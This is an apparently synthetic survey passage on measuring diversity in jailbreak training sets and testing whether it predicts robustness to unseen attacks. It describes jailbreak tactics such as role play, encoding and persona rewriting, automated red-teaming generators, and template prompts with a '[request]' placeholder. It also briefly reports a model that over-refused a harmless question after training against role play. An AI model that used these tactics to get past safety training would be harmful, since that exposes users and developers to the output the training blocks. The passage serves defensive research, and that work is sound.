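# Measures of diversity in jailbreak training sets and whether they predict robustness to unseen attacks

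## What a diversity measure would have to predict

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a safety-trained language model give an answer that its developers trained it to refuse. Developers defend against jailbreaks in part by collecting examples and training the model on them, and they often describe a good collection as "diverse". Diversity can be measured by how few word sequences the prompts share, how far apart they are in meaning, or how many kinds of trick they contain. It would be useful if one of these measures could predict, before training, how well the trained model will resist attacks missing from the collection, because training runs cost money and nobody can collect attacks that do not exist yet. An experiment to test whether any of these measures predicts this has to meet several conditions at once.

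### Jailbreaks and training against them

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives a definition of a jailbreak attack that is still useful. The attacker starts with a prompt P that asks for something the developer trained the model to avoid, then submits a modified prompt P′. The attack succeeds if the model gives an on-topic response to P. For example, "[request]" might become "Stay in character as an expert who explains [request]", which uses role play, or "How did people [request] in the past?", which uses a change of tense. Each of these devices is a tactic, and attackers combine tactics freely. An attack family is a group of jailbreaks that share a tactic or a generating method. People write some families by hand and post them online, while programs produce others, for example by searching for a string of characters to append to the request.

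To train a model against these adversarial prompts through supervised fine-tuning, a developer pairs each prompt with a safe response and adjusts the model's weights to make that response more probable. Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) built 18,773 such pairs for *TRIDENT*. A language model with its safety training removed wrote the harmful prompts, and GPT-4o mini wrote refusals that cite an ethical or legal reason and offer some constructive help.

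Preference optimization trains a model on bad answers as well as good ones. Its common form, direct preference optimization, uses triplets of a question, a chosen answer and a discarded answer, and raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the discarded one. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) kept only questions that had drawn an unsafe answer from the model they were about to train, and used that answer as the discarded one. The chosen answers came from two unrelated models. Training on about 2,000 triplets lowered the rate of successful attacks by 10% to 30% and cost around $3 for a model with 8 billion parameters.

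### How to score robustness

Researchers usually measure robustness by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack prompts that draw a harmful answer. The defense rate is the remaining share. Tests produce thousands of answers, so an automated judge, often another language model, decides which ones count as harmful.

Judges make mistakes. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues had people label answers to 1,000 requests and found that their judge, Llama Guard 3, agreed with the labellers 77.67% of the time, slightly more often than the labellers agreed with each other (75.48%). *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on the same human-labelled data. On 330 answers that contained no outright refusals, even the weakest judges had respectable accuracy. JailbreakBench's judge, for example, scored 85.5%, but its precision was 64.7%, so about a third of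 the answers it counted as successful jailbreaks were failures according to the human labels.

Errors of this kind would matter less if they fell evenly on every model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show why they may not. If α is the true success rate, the rate that a judge reports is on average

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their worked example two models both have a true rate of 0.5, and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet it reports 0.60 for one and 0.46 for the other. Models trained on different safety sets may well refuse in different styles, so a judge could produce a gap between them out of nothing.

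The number of tries matters even more. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, sampled 50 answers to each at a high randomness setting, and counted a request as a success if any answer was harmful. The success rate was 0.83, whereas an earlier study with a different judge had reported 0.31 for single tries on the same requests. Any comparison of training sets therefore has to fix the judge and the number of tries.

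### Why narrow training came into doubt

The case for variety owes a good deal to an observation in *Jailbroken*. Wei and colleagues ran 30 jailbreak methods against GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, Anthropic's model of April 2023. Their 32 harmful requests came from the developers' own red-teaming, that is, from organized attempts by testers to draw harmful output from a model. Claude v1.3 refused every request under every role-play attack, including one that worked on GPT-4 for 75% of the requests. Public documents gave some evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude specifically to refuse harmful role play. The protection did not travel. An attack that combined several simple devices, among them writing the request in an encoded form, drew harmful answers from Claude for 84% of the requests, and for every request at least one of the tested attacks succeeded. (That last figure is a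 best-of-28 score, so it should not be set beside the zero for role play as if the two measured the same thing.)

Claude also refused a harmless control question placed inside the role-play prompts, so the training seems to have taught it to refuse the role-play framing itself.

Wei and colleagues called the broader problem mismatched generalization. A model learns to follow instructions from a huge and varied body of text but learns to refuse from a much smaller one, so it can understand some forms of request that it was never trained to refuse. If that is the cause, the obvious remedy is to widen the safety data. Their explanation remained a hypothesis because they could not inspect either company's training data.

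Later evidence is mixed. The defense in *AttentionSwitch* (2026) rescales selected attention heads, the components of a model that move information between words. After training on plain harmful requests, with no jailbreaks among the harmful examples, it rejected 96.44% of attacks on average. Training on those requests plus two families of jailbreaks gave 96.58%, and training on hand-written jailbreaks alone gave 98.32%. If ordinary fine-tuning behaved like this, variety of tactics would add almost nothing, leaving a diversity measure with almost nothing to predict. But rescaling a few heads is a much lighter intervention than fine-tuning, and it may mostly amplify refusal behavior the model already had.

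### Variety of topics and variety of tactics

A collection can be diverse in what its prompts ask for or in how they ask. A thousand blunt requests on 27 harmful topics vary widely in topic but not in tactic, while a single request rewritten in 20 ways varies only in tactic.

Some datasets are built to keep topic and attack style separate. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues labelled 2,949 harmful questions with 27 topics, then applied 20 attack styles to them, producing a dataset of 61,830 prompts. Wu and colleagues split diversity into wording, malicious intent and jailbreak tactic. One of their two datasets varies the wording and the intent, and the other adds six methods of rewriting the request.

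A measure that pools variety in topics and tactics may predict robustness poorly, because it can rise when only the topics become more varied. Adding questions about a new crime to a set of direct requests will probably spread the prompts further apart in meaning, but the set will still contain no jailbreaks. The requests that defeated Claude v1.3 came from red-teaming sets that had informed safety training, and 16 of them were chosen to cover every category of harm in one such set. Their topics were therefore familiar, and they succeeded because of their tactics.

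### Three grades of "held out"

Researchers use "held out" for tests that vary widely in difficulty. The easiest is a same-generator test, in which they split one collection at random, train on most of it and test on the rest. The test prompts are new, but they come from the same program or people as the training prompts and share their templates and habits.

Testing on random splits can overstate robustness to unseen attacks, as work on classifiers that flag malicious prompts shows. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) assembled 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts, some malicious and some benign, and trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of language models. It scored them by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random malicious prompt above a random benign one. For classifiers built on Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.996 with random splits but fell to 0.912 when each dataset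 was held out in turn for testing. Part of the reason is that a classifier could tell from the activations which dataset a prompt came from, with 96.6% accuracy, and many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so recognizing the source often revealed the label. The size of the drop may not carry over from these detectors to safety-trained models, but fine-tuning a model on a single source also gives it the opportunity to learn that source's quirks.

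In a cross-attack test, which is harder, the developer trains the model on prompts from one attack generator and tests it on prompts from another. How much the test shows depends on how much the generators have in common. If both rely on role play, for example, the model may see new wording but not a new tactic.

In an omitted-family test, the researcher removes every jailbreak that uses a given tactic from the training data, then tests the model on those jailbreaks. This comes closest to the situation a developer fears, a new kind of attack after release, but someone has to decide where one family ends and the next begins. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues trained on 11 attack styles and tested on 9 others, with no topics shared between the two sets, which is stricter than most splits. Yet one published method, which rewrites a request and sets it in a frame such as a code file or a teacher's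 lesson, supplied two of the training styles and one of the test styles, so the split does not fully separate methods.

Below, a "held-out attack" means one whose family or generating method was absent from training. New prompts from a generator used in training do not count.

### What the test requires

A diversity measure meant to predict robustness to unseen attacks must be computed from the training set alone. One candidate is embedding spread, the average distance between prompts once a model has turned them into vectors. A measure that compares the training set with the test attacks could be informative, but nobody can compute it for an attack that does not exist yet. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) tested more than 40 measures on over 10,000 image classifiers under the same rule, which let a measure depend on the model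 and its training data but not on the validation data. The rule can exclude useful measures. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (Sourget, Claßen and colleagues, 2026), which used chest X-rays and a toy image set, found only limited correlation between classifier performance and the image and metadata measures that need no reference data. A measure of distance from a reference set did better, as did measures of semantic diversity.

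The researcher also needs several training sets that differ in the diversity measure and in as little else as possible. *Beyond Scale* (2023) has a good example from pretraining. Its models all had the same design and 51.5 million parameters, and each trained on 1.31 billion tokens, so only the diversity of the text varied.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025) provide the closest template for fine-tuning in *From Macro to Micro*. They started from 117,000 prompts and replaced the original responses with new ones from a single model. They then drew series of equal-sized sets, usually seven per series, ranging from the least to the most diverse that a given selection method allowed. They fine-tuned the same base model on each set and scored the resulting models on general helpfulness. The study doesn't measure robustness to jailbreaks, but its design would transfer almost unchanged. A safety version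 would use adversarial prompts with safe responses and measure ASR on held-out attacks instead of helpfulness.

Keeping the responses comparable matters because a study that lets them vary along with the prompts can attribute to the prompts an effect that comes from the responses. Fine-tuning teaches a model to produce responses. Li and colleagues found that scores rose when they selected for variety of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) in the responses, but fell at all three set sizes when they selected for it in the prompts.

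### Rank correlation

Once each training set has a diversity value and a robustness score, the remaining question is whether the two rank the sets in the same order. The example below is invented and uses five sets of equal size.

| Training set | Embedding spread | Rank | Defense rate on held-out attacks | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 1 | 52% | 1 |
| B | 0.38 | 2 | 61% | 3 |
| C | 0.45 | 3 | 58% | 2 |
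| D | 0.51 | 4 | 74% | 5 |
| E | 0.60 | 5 | 70% | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation uses the difference d between the two ranks of each set. Here the differences are 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and their squares add up to 4. For n sets without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{24}{120} = 0.8.$$

A value of 1 means identical order, −1 means reversed order, and values near 0 mean no consistent relation. If ASR is used instead of defense rate, the sign flips, so a good predictor would score near −1.

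Jiang and colleagues used Kendall's version, which compares pairs. Five sets make ten pairs. Spread and defense rate agree on which member is higher in eight of them and disagree in two (B with C, D with E), so Kendall's coefficient is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Both versions ignore the size of the gaps. That suits developers choosing among collections, who mostly want to know which is best. But it also means the three-point gap between B and C counts as much as a real difference, even though it might vanish if someone repeated the training with another random seed.

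Five sets is also very few. If spread were unrelated to robustness and every ordering were equally likely, 8 of the 120 possible orderings, or about one in fifteen, would give a coefficient of 0.8 or more. With six measures unrelated to robustness or to each other, the chance that at least one reaches 0.8 on the same five sets is about one in three. With ten sets, a single measure would reach 0.8 by chance less than once in a hundred times.

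### What can pass for an effect of diversity

A high coefficient over many training sets can still mislead, because a third factor may affect both diversity and robustness. Jiang and colleagues considered a hypothetical measure that reflects only a network's depth and is otherwise random. Across all their models, it would have a Kendall coefficient of 0.362, which would make it look modestly predictive. The coefficient fell to 0.11 when they compared only models that differed in one setting at a time and averaged over the settings.

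For safety data, the simplest alternative explanation is quantity. Larger collections tend to contain more tactics, and Li and colleagues found that models trained on 30,000 examples generally outperformed models trained on 10,000. Response quality is another possible explanation. In the same study, average response length correlated with scores at 0.73, more strongly than any diversity measure did. Li and colleagues then built sets in which every response was roughly 500 tokens long, and token diversity was still related to score. Few studies of safety data include a similar check.

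Attack strength is harder to separate from diversity. Wu and colleagues kept a rewritten prompt only if it got past the safety training of Llama 3.1 8B, so their more varied dataset also contains only attacks that worked on that model. The same problem arises in *DARWIN* (2026), where an attacking model and a guard model train against each other while the attacker's list of strategies grows. As the list grew from 50 strategies to 200, ASR on attack families excluded from training fell from 54% to 26%, while a baseline that stayed at 50 strategies only got down to 49%. The attackers were also getting stronger. The one with 150 strategies succeeded 84% of the time against the guard from the 50-strategy stage. The guard may therefore have improved because it saw more kinds of attack, or because it saw stronger ones.

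A set with more tactics is also more likely to contain the tactic used in the test, and the model may be robust only because of that overlap. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) trained a defense that steers a model's internal activations, first on one attack family, then on two, three and finally all six, and scored harmfulness on all six each time (lower is better). The average score on the families still missing from training was 32.3 with one training family, 29.2 with two and 29.6 with three. The average over all six families changed more, falling from 28.4 to 21.2, 17.2 and 5.9. This looks like a strong effect of diversity, but the average includes the families used in training. One attack, in which a second model keeps rewriting the request, scored 38.5, 37.5 and 35.7 while it was absent from training, and 7.8 once it was included.

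## Measuring spread in wording and in embeddings

Some of the simplest diversity measures count how often words repeat across a set of prompts. Others measure distances between the prompts' embeddings, which are vectors a model assigns so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Neither kind directly measures the variety of jailbreak tactics. Both may still correlate with it, but this depends on the set of prompts and on settings that differ between papers.

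The two invented sets below show how. Each has four prompts of seven words, with "[request]" counting as one word.

| | Prompt | Tactic | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Pretend you are a pirate explaining [request] | role play | (1, 0, 0) |
| A2 | Act like my grandmother and describe [request] | role play | (0, 1, 0) |
| A3 | Stay in character as someone teaching [request] | role play | (0.28, 0.96, 0) |
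| A4 | Play the villain who once planned [request] | role play | (0.96, 0.28, 0) |
| B1 | Tell me as a pirate about [request] | role play | (0.96, 0.28, 0) |
| B2 | Tell me in secret code about [request] | encoding | (0.96, −0.28, 0) |
| B3 | Tell me in a poem about [request] | change of format | (0.96, 0, 0.28) |
| B4 | Tell me for a novel about [request] | fictional purpose | (0.96, 0, −0.28) |

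Set A uses one tactic in very different words, while set B uses four tactics in nearly the same words. The example embeddings have three coordinates, whereas real ones have hundreds, and each example vector has length 1. In set A, the vectors for the pirate and villain prompts are close together, as are those for the grandmother and teacher prompts, but the two pairs are far apart. The vectors in set B share a large first coordinate, as those of prompts built on one sentence might, and differ slightly in the other two.

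### Repeated words

The type-token ratio divides the number of different words in a text by the total number of words. It runs from just above 0 to 1, and a higher value means more variety. Set A contains 28 words, 25 of them different because only "[request]" repeats, so its ratio is 25/28, or 0.89. Set B also contains 28 words, but only 13 are different, so its ratio is 0.46.

These figures pool the four prompts. Computing the ratio for each prompt and then averaging gives 1.00 for both sets, since no single prompt repeats a word. That version detects repetition within prompts, which matters much less for a training set than repetition between them.

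Distinct-n extends the ratio to n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, studied ways of making a language model's answers more varied, and defined it over a pooled group of texts:

$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

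Distinct-n also ranges from 0 to 1, with higher values for more diverse sets, and distinct-1 is the pooled type-token ratio. Sets A and B each have 24 word pairs. All 24 are different in set A and 17 are different in set B, so distinct-2 is 1.00 for A and 0.71 for B. Long n-grams repeat less often than short ones, so a distinct-3 score from one paper isn't comparable with a distinct-1 score from another.

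Self-BLEU borrows a score from machine translation. BLEU compares a text with one or more reference texts. For each n it uses a precision, p with subscript n, which is the share of the text's n-grams that also occur in a reference. (A word that appears twice counts twice only if some reference has it twice.) BLEU then combines the precisions up to a maximum length N:

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \times (p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_N)^{1/N}$$

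BP is a penalty for texts shorter than their references, and translators usually set N to 4. Self-BLEU scores each prompt in a set of m prompts with all the others as its references, then averages:

$$\text{self-BLEU} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \text{BLEU}(x_i, \{x_j\}_{j \neq i})$$

Self-BLEU runs from 0 to 1, and a lower value means a more diverse set. Some papers report 1 minus self-BLEU so that a higher value means more diversity.

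With single words only (N = 1), each prompt in set A shares one word in seven with the rest of its set, and self-BLEU is 0.14. The prompts in set B share five or six words in seven, and self-BLEU is 0.75. With N = 4, both sets score 0 and so look perfectly diverse, because no run of four words occurs in two prompts of either set and a single zero precision makes the whole product zero. Many implementations add a small constant to prevent this, but the score of a set of short prompts then depends partly on the constant.

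### Distances between vectors

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity. Embedding spread usually means the average of this distance over all pairs in the set:

$$D = \frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left(1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)\right)$$

A higher value means a more diverse set. Wang, Yang and colleagues give the range as 0 to 1. A single pair can reach 2, but the average over m prompts can't exceed m/(m − 1), because many vectors cannot all point away from one another. The maximum for a large set is very close to 1. In the example, D is 0.50 for set A and 0.10 for set B.

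The distance to the nearest neighbor uses only the closest other prompt for each one:

$$D_{NN} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\min_{j \neq i}\left(1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)\right)$$

It ranges from 0 to the same maximum as D, and a higher value again means more diversity. Set B now scores higher than set A, 0.08 against 0.04, because every prompt in set A has a near-duplicate. The wide gap between set A's two pairs raised the mean distance but does not affect the distance to the nearest neighbor.

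Clustering inertia comes from k-means, an algorithm that places k centers among the vectors so as to minimize the total squared distance from each vector to its nearest center. That minimum is the inertia:

$$I_k = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \lVert e_i - \mu_{c(i)} \rVert^2$$

where μ with subscript c(i) is the center nearest to prompt i. Higher values mean more diversity. For vectors of length 1 the inertia lies between 0 and m, and it falls as k grows. With one center, set A has an inertia of 1.49 and set B 0.31. This adds nothing new, because with one center and vectors of length 1 the inertia is always (m − 1) times D. With two centers, one for each of its pairs, set A drops to 0.08 while set B has 0.16. So the choice of k decides which set looks more diverse.

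Wang, Yang and colleagues also use the Vendi score, which estimates how many really different items a set contains. It starts from a table K of the similarities between all pairs, divides the table by m, and takes its eigenvalues λ. These are numbers that add up to 1 and describe how evenly the vectors spread over independent directions. The score is

$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{m} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

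It is 1 if all the prompts are identical and m if every pair has similarity 0. Set A scores 1.93, close to 2, the number of pairs visible in its vectors. Set B scores 1.39.

### Counting unique successful attacks

Red-teaming studies often measure diversity with a count instead of an average. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write attacks and counts the distinct ones that succeed. The attacker writes 1,024 prompts, the target model answers each one five times, and a judge scores the answers for harmfulness. A prompt succeeds if its average score exceeds 0.5. Clustering groups the successful prompts by the similarity of their embeddings, with a threshold of 0.7, and the number of groups is the number of unique attacks. The count ranges from 0 to the number of successful prompts, and a higher count means more diversity.

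Kwon and colleagues use greedy clustering, which typically works in one pass. The first prompt starts a group. Each later prompt joins an existing group if its similarity to that group's first member reaches the threshold, and otherwise starts a new one.

If all eight example prompts succeed, then at a threshold of 0.7 set A has two unique attacks and set B has only one, because every pair in set B has a similarity of at least 0.84. At 0.9 both sets have two. At 0.95 set A still has two, but all four prompts in set B count as unique. Kwon and colleagues also varied the threshold. The counts for most of the older methods leveled off early, while those for the GFlowNet attackers, the family that includes their own method, kept rising.

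The count includes only successful attacks, so it also depends on which model is attacked. A developer can still compute it by attacking the model before safety training.

The next table collects the results.

| Measure | More diverse when | Set A | Set B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio (same as distinct-1) | higher | 0.89 | 0.46 | A |
| Distinct-2 | higher | 1.00 | 0.71 | A |
| Self-BLEU, single words | lower | 0.14 | 0.75 | A |
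| Self-BLEU, up to four words | lower | 0 | 0 | tie |
| Mean pairwise cosine distance | higher | 0.50 | 0.10 | A |
| Nearest-neighbor distance | higher | 0.04 | 0.08 | B |
| Inertia, one center | higher | 1.49 | 0.31 | A |
| Inertia, two centers | higher | 0.08 | 0.16 | B |
| Vendi score | higher | 1.93 | 1.39 | A |
| Unique attacks, threshold 0.7 | higher | 2 | 1 | A |
| Unique attacks, threshold 0.95 | higher | 2 | 4 | B |
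| Number of tactics | higher | 1 | 4 | B |

Set B leads in three of the embedding rows because its vectors happen to be evenly spaced. Those measures don't detect tactics, and they would give the same numbers if the small differences between the vectors came from spelling. The example shows only that a wording or embedding measure can rank two sets in the opposite order from a tactic count, not how often that happens in real data.

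### What moves the numbers when the tactics stay the same

The most familiar problem is that prompt length affects these scores. Adding "Please give me a full answer" to the end of every prompt in set A leaves the tactic unchanged, but lowers the type-token ratio from 0.89 to 0.58 and raises single-word self-BLEU from 0.14 to 0.54. Longer prompts have the same effect even without a shared ending, because common words such as "the" and "of" recur.

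Wang, Yang and colleagues include a corrected version of distinct-n for this reason. If a set has U different n-grams out of G, and V different n-grams are possible, then

$$\text{EAD-}n = \frac{U}{V\left[1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{G}\right]}$$

The denominator is the number of different n-grams expected in G random draws, with all V equally likely. For 20,000 tokens of text and a vocabulary of 128,000, the correction raises distinct-1 by only about 8%. For pairs of tokens, V is more than 16 billion and the correction is negligible. Real text also repeats common words far sooner than it would if all words were equally likely, so some of the length effect should remain even for single words.

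Prompt length can also distort embedding comparisons. Jailbreaks that share a long template will tend to have similar vectors. Many embedding models cut off text beyond a fixed length, so two prompts that open with the same long preamble could have identical vectors even if they use different tactics after it.

Sample size also affects these measures. If every prompt in set A is included twice, the type-token ratio halves to 0.45, self-BLEU rises to 1, the nearest-neighbor distance drops to 0, and the mean pairwise distance falls from 0.50 to 0.43. The Vendi score stays at 1.93 and the number of unique attacks stays at 2. Real collections do not grow by exact copying, but the direction is usually the same. A larger set has more reference texts for self-BLEU and more candidates for nearest neighbor, so it looks less diverse by both measures. The number of unique attacks, however, tends to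 rise as the set grows. A fair comparison therefore needs sets of equal size, like those that Li and colleagues built for helpfulness training, or equal-sized random samples from each set.

The choice of embedding model can reverse a ranking. The vectors above reflect an imaginary model that places prompts mostly by scene and wording. A second model might place them by tactic, so that the four role-play prompts of set A lie close together and the four tactics of set B spread out. If it swapped the two sets' vectors, every embedding result in the table would switch columns. General-purpose sentence models learn similarity of meaning, and it is unclear how much that similarity depends on the tactics that get a request past safety training. Wang, Yang and colleagues cautiously treat the cosine distance under each embedding model as a separate metric.

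Nonsense text makes a set of prompts look more diverse on wording measures. Adding seven random strings to each prompt in set B, all 28 different, raises the type-token ratio from 0.46 to 0.73 and lowers single-word self-BLEU from 0.75 to 0.38. If the strings have no effect on the target model, the attacks in the set are no more varied than before.

Wang, Yang and colleagues saw the same thing in practice on ordinary writing tasks. Their method produces a text by switching, word by word, between a model that has had instruction and safety training and the same model before that training. As a check, they also switched at random. Random switching scored 0.493 on trade-offs between quality and variety of wording, almost equal to the 0.495 of their best rule, but 0.409 against 0.452 on trade-offs between quality and variety of meaning. It produced none of the best trade-offs on one of the meaning-based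 measures, semantic entropy, which is calculated by grouping answers that imply one another and measuring how evenly they spread over the groups. They also found that a high randomness setting made the trained model write long, poor texts that scored well for variety of wording.

Gibberish is a particular problem in red-teaming because, as Kwon and colleagues report, a harmfulness classifier may give it a score of 0.2 or 0.3, which is enough for an attacking model to learn to produce it. They gave no credit to any prompt whose seven least likely tokens had too low an average probability under a reference language model. A similar filter would be sensible before computing any measure of spread in wording on machine-written attacks.

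### Settings in recent red-teaming papers

*PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite harmful requests in the voice of a persona, such as a political strategist or a yoga instructor. Its main diversity score, chosen to match earlier work, is 1 minus self-BLEU on single words. The paper adds two embedding measures. Distance_Nearest takes the embedding of each successful prompt and subtracts the embedding of the most similar unsuccessful one. Each difference vector describes the small change that turned a failure into a success, and the measure is the average straight-line distance between all pairs of these vectors. Distance_Seed works the same way but subtracts the embedding of the original request.

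The name Distance_Nearest is misleading. The appendix of *PersonaTeaming* describes it as each prompt's distance from its nearest neighbor, but the formula gives a mean pairwise distance between differences. A set of near-identical successful prompts could score fairly high if each had a different failed prompt near it.

On GPT-4o, the wording and embedding measures often disagree. Without personas, the wording score was 0.61, Distance_Nearest 0.92 and Distance_Seed 1.65. With a "historical revisionist" persona, the wording score fell to 0.51 while Distance_Nearest rose to 0.96. With a stay-at-home mother persona, the wording score hardly changed (0.60), but Distance_Seed rose to 1.85, the highest of all nine conditions. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop in wording scores for fixed personas to the persona elements that all the prompts share. Set B is similar, because its common frame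 raises self-BLEU however much the prompts otherwise differ.

The disagreements are not large, however. *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same work, reported spreads of 0.14 to 0.19 alongside the Distance_Nearest values, several times the rise from 0.92 to 0.96. The revisionist persona's wording score, averaged over the six models in the 2026 version, was 0.580, compared with 0.592 without a persona, and its Distance_Nearest was 0.937, compared with 0.923.

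The measures disagree much more in *Stable-GFlowNet*. Kwon and colleagues compared five attackers, each writing 1,024 prompts, and averaged the results over three runs. They embedded the prompts with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small general-purpose model that Deng and colleagues also used.

| Attacker | Unique attacks | Embedding diversity | Self-BLEU | Distinct-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with examples | 21 | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.94 |
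| Jailbreak-R1 | 75 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.98 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 33 | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Standard GFlowNet | 18 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 134 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.38 |

Stable-GFlowNet produces by far the most unique attacks of the five methods, but it ranks fourth on each of the other three measures. Jailbreak-R1, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, ranks first on all three.

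Most of the conflict probably comes from differences in the number of successful attacks. In a separate comparison, Kwon and colleagues listed 976 successful prompts for Stable-GFlowNet and 79 for Jailbreak-R1. Greedy clustering found 107 groups in the first set and 78 in the second, so about one in nine of Stable-GFlowNet's successes was unique, compared with nearly all of Jailbreak-R1's. The number of groups therefore depends on both how varied the attacks are and how often they work. That is reasonable for red-teamers who want to find as many weaknesses as possible, but it is harder to defend as a measure of a training set's diversity, because a set with more unique attacks may just contain more attacks that work.

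The clustering method changes the ranking too. Kwon and colleagues repeated the count with HDBSCAN, which forms clusters from dense regions and leaves out isolated points.

| Attacker | Successful prompts | Groups, greedy clustering | Groups, HDBSCAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with examples | 29 | 23 | 3 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 79 | 78 | 8 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 38 | 33 | 5 |
| Standard GFlowNet | 962 | 15 | 18 |
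| Stable-GFlowNet | 976 | 107 | 81 |

The standard GFlowNet moves from last place to second, and Jailbreak-R1 falls from 78 groups to 8. Its attacks were so unlike one another that few of them formed a dense region, and HDBSCAN in effect penalized it for that. A third method, the Louvain algorithm, which looks for communities in the network of similarities, gave counts close to those of greedy clustering for every attacker except Stable-GFlowNet, which dropped to 88. Stable-GFlowNet stayed first under all three. (The row for Rainbow Teaming deserves less trust than the others, because 38 successes out of 1,024 do not fit the success rate of 66% that the paper reports for it elsewhere.)

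Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) object to this whole way of measuring in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*. They describe two measures that earlier researchers used to reward attacking models for variety. One is the negative sum of self-BLEU scores for n-grams of length 1 to some maximum K, and the other is the negative sum of a prompt's cosine similarities to earlier prompts. Both depend on arbitrary settings. The range of the first grows with K, so a value from a study with K = 4 isn't comparable with the single-word score of Deng and colleagues. The range of the second grows with the number of earlier prompts because it is a sum.

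Wang, Xue and colleagues object mainly that neither measure captures the strategy of an attack. Two prompts can differ greatly in wording or embedding and still be the same kind of attack. They add that a similarity threshold is hard to choose, because a badly chosen one harms either quality or diversity. Thresholds can vary even within one paper. *Stable-GFlowNet* adds a prompt to the attacker's memory of past successes only if its similarity to the others is below 0.4, but uses 0.7 for the final count. Wang, Xue and colleagues prefer to sort attacks into a grid of 14 kinds of harm and 11 attack styles and count the filled cells.

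Results from Wang, Xue and colleagues suggest that embedding diversity is a weak but not useless guide to tactics. Against Llama 3.1 8B, an attacker trained only to succeed filled 58% of the cells in the grid. A GFlowNet attacker, which they say considers only the diversity of embeddings, filled 74%. Their own method, which trains directly on the grid, filled 96%. The order was the same against two other models. The first two attackers also differ in their training algorithm, so the gain from 58% to 74% may not come entirely from the embedding measure.

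## Counting tactics and topics covered

A developer can also count tactics without inferring them from wording or embeddings. This takes a list of tactics and a labeller, usually a language model, that marks which tactics each prompt uses. Some researchers build the list from jailbreaks that people have written. Others fix a short list in advance and generate prompts for each tactic.

### Mining a list from conversations

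*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) mined a list of jailbreak tactics from two public logs of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. The researchers started with single-turn conversations (one question, one answer) in which OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged either side as harmful. To remove plain requests, they sent the questions to Tulu2-7B, a model with only light safety training, and kept those that drew a harmful answer according to the classifier Llama Guard. That left about 16,850 prompts.

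The researchers read about 200 of these and defined 35 seed tactics, such as burying the request in irrelevant details or dictating how the model must begin its answer. GPT-4 then used the list to label every prompt. For each one, it extracted the plain request, named the tactics it found, quoted the passage where each appeared and gave a reason. If no listed tactic fitted, it could propose a new one with a one-sentence definition. Some of the tactics it proposed had not been systematically documented before, such as opening with a content warning or hiding the request in humor. GPT-4 recorded 105,438 tactics, an average of 6.26 per prompt.

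Many of these were the same tactic under different names, so the researchers embedded the definitions rather than the names and merged similar ones, using a clustering threshold of 0.75. This left 5,688 clusters.

The WildJailbreak dataset contains 82,728 harmful jailbreaks built from a list of mined tactics. Mixtral 8×7B or GPT-4 wrote them by rewriting plain harmful requests, using two to seven tactics drawn at random for each request. Adding 200,000 examples from the dataset to the fine-tuning data of Llama 2 7B cut the model's attack success rate on a separate collection of jailbreaks from 66.0% to 14.0%, but the experiment did not vary the number of tactics.

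### Fixing a grid in advance

The other design comes from Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*. They crossed 10 categories of risk, such as fraud or self-harm, with 10 attack styles, such as role play or misspelling. Each of the 100 cells in this grid holds one prompt, and a search procedure repeats four steps to improve them:

1. Pick a prompt from the grid and a cell to write for, favoring cells whose current prompts work badly.
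2. Have a language model rewrite the prompt, first for the new cell's risk category and then for its attack style.
3. Discard the result if its wording is too close to the prompt it came from.
4. Send it to the target model, and let a judge model compare the answer with the one that the cell's current prompt drew. The prompt with the less safe answer keeps the cell.

After 2,000 rounds against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, each grid held 100 prompts, about 92% of which succeeded. *Ruby Teaming* (2024) later added a memory of recent successful rewrites as a third dimension. This gives the rewriting model more to work from but does not increase the number of tactics.

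Wang, Xue and colleagues count filled cells in a grid of the same design. The lists in these grids are hundreds of times shorter than WildTeaming's, and the researchers know each list's length before they write any prompts.

### Coverage, entropy and tactics per prompt

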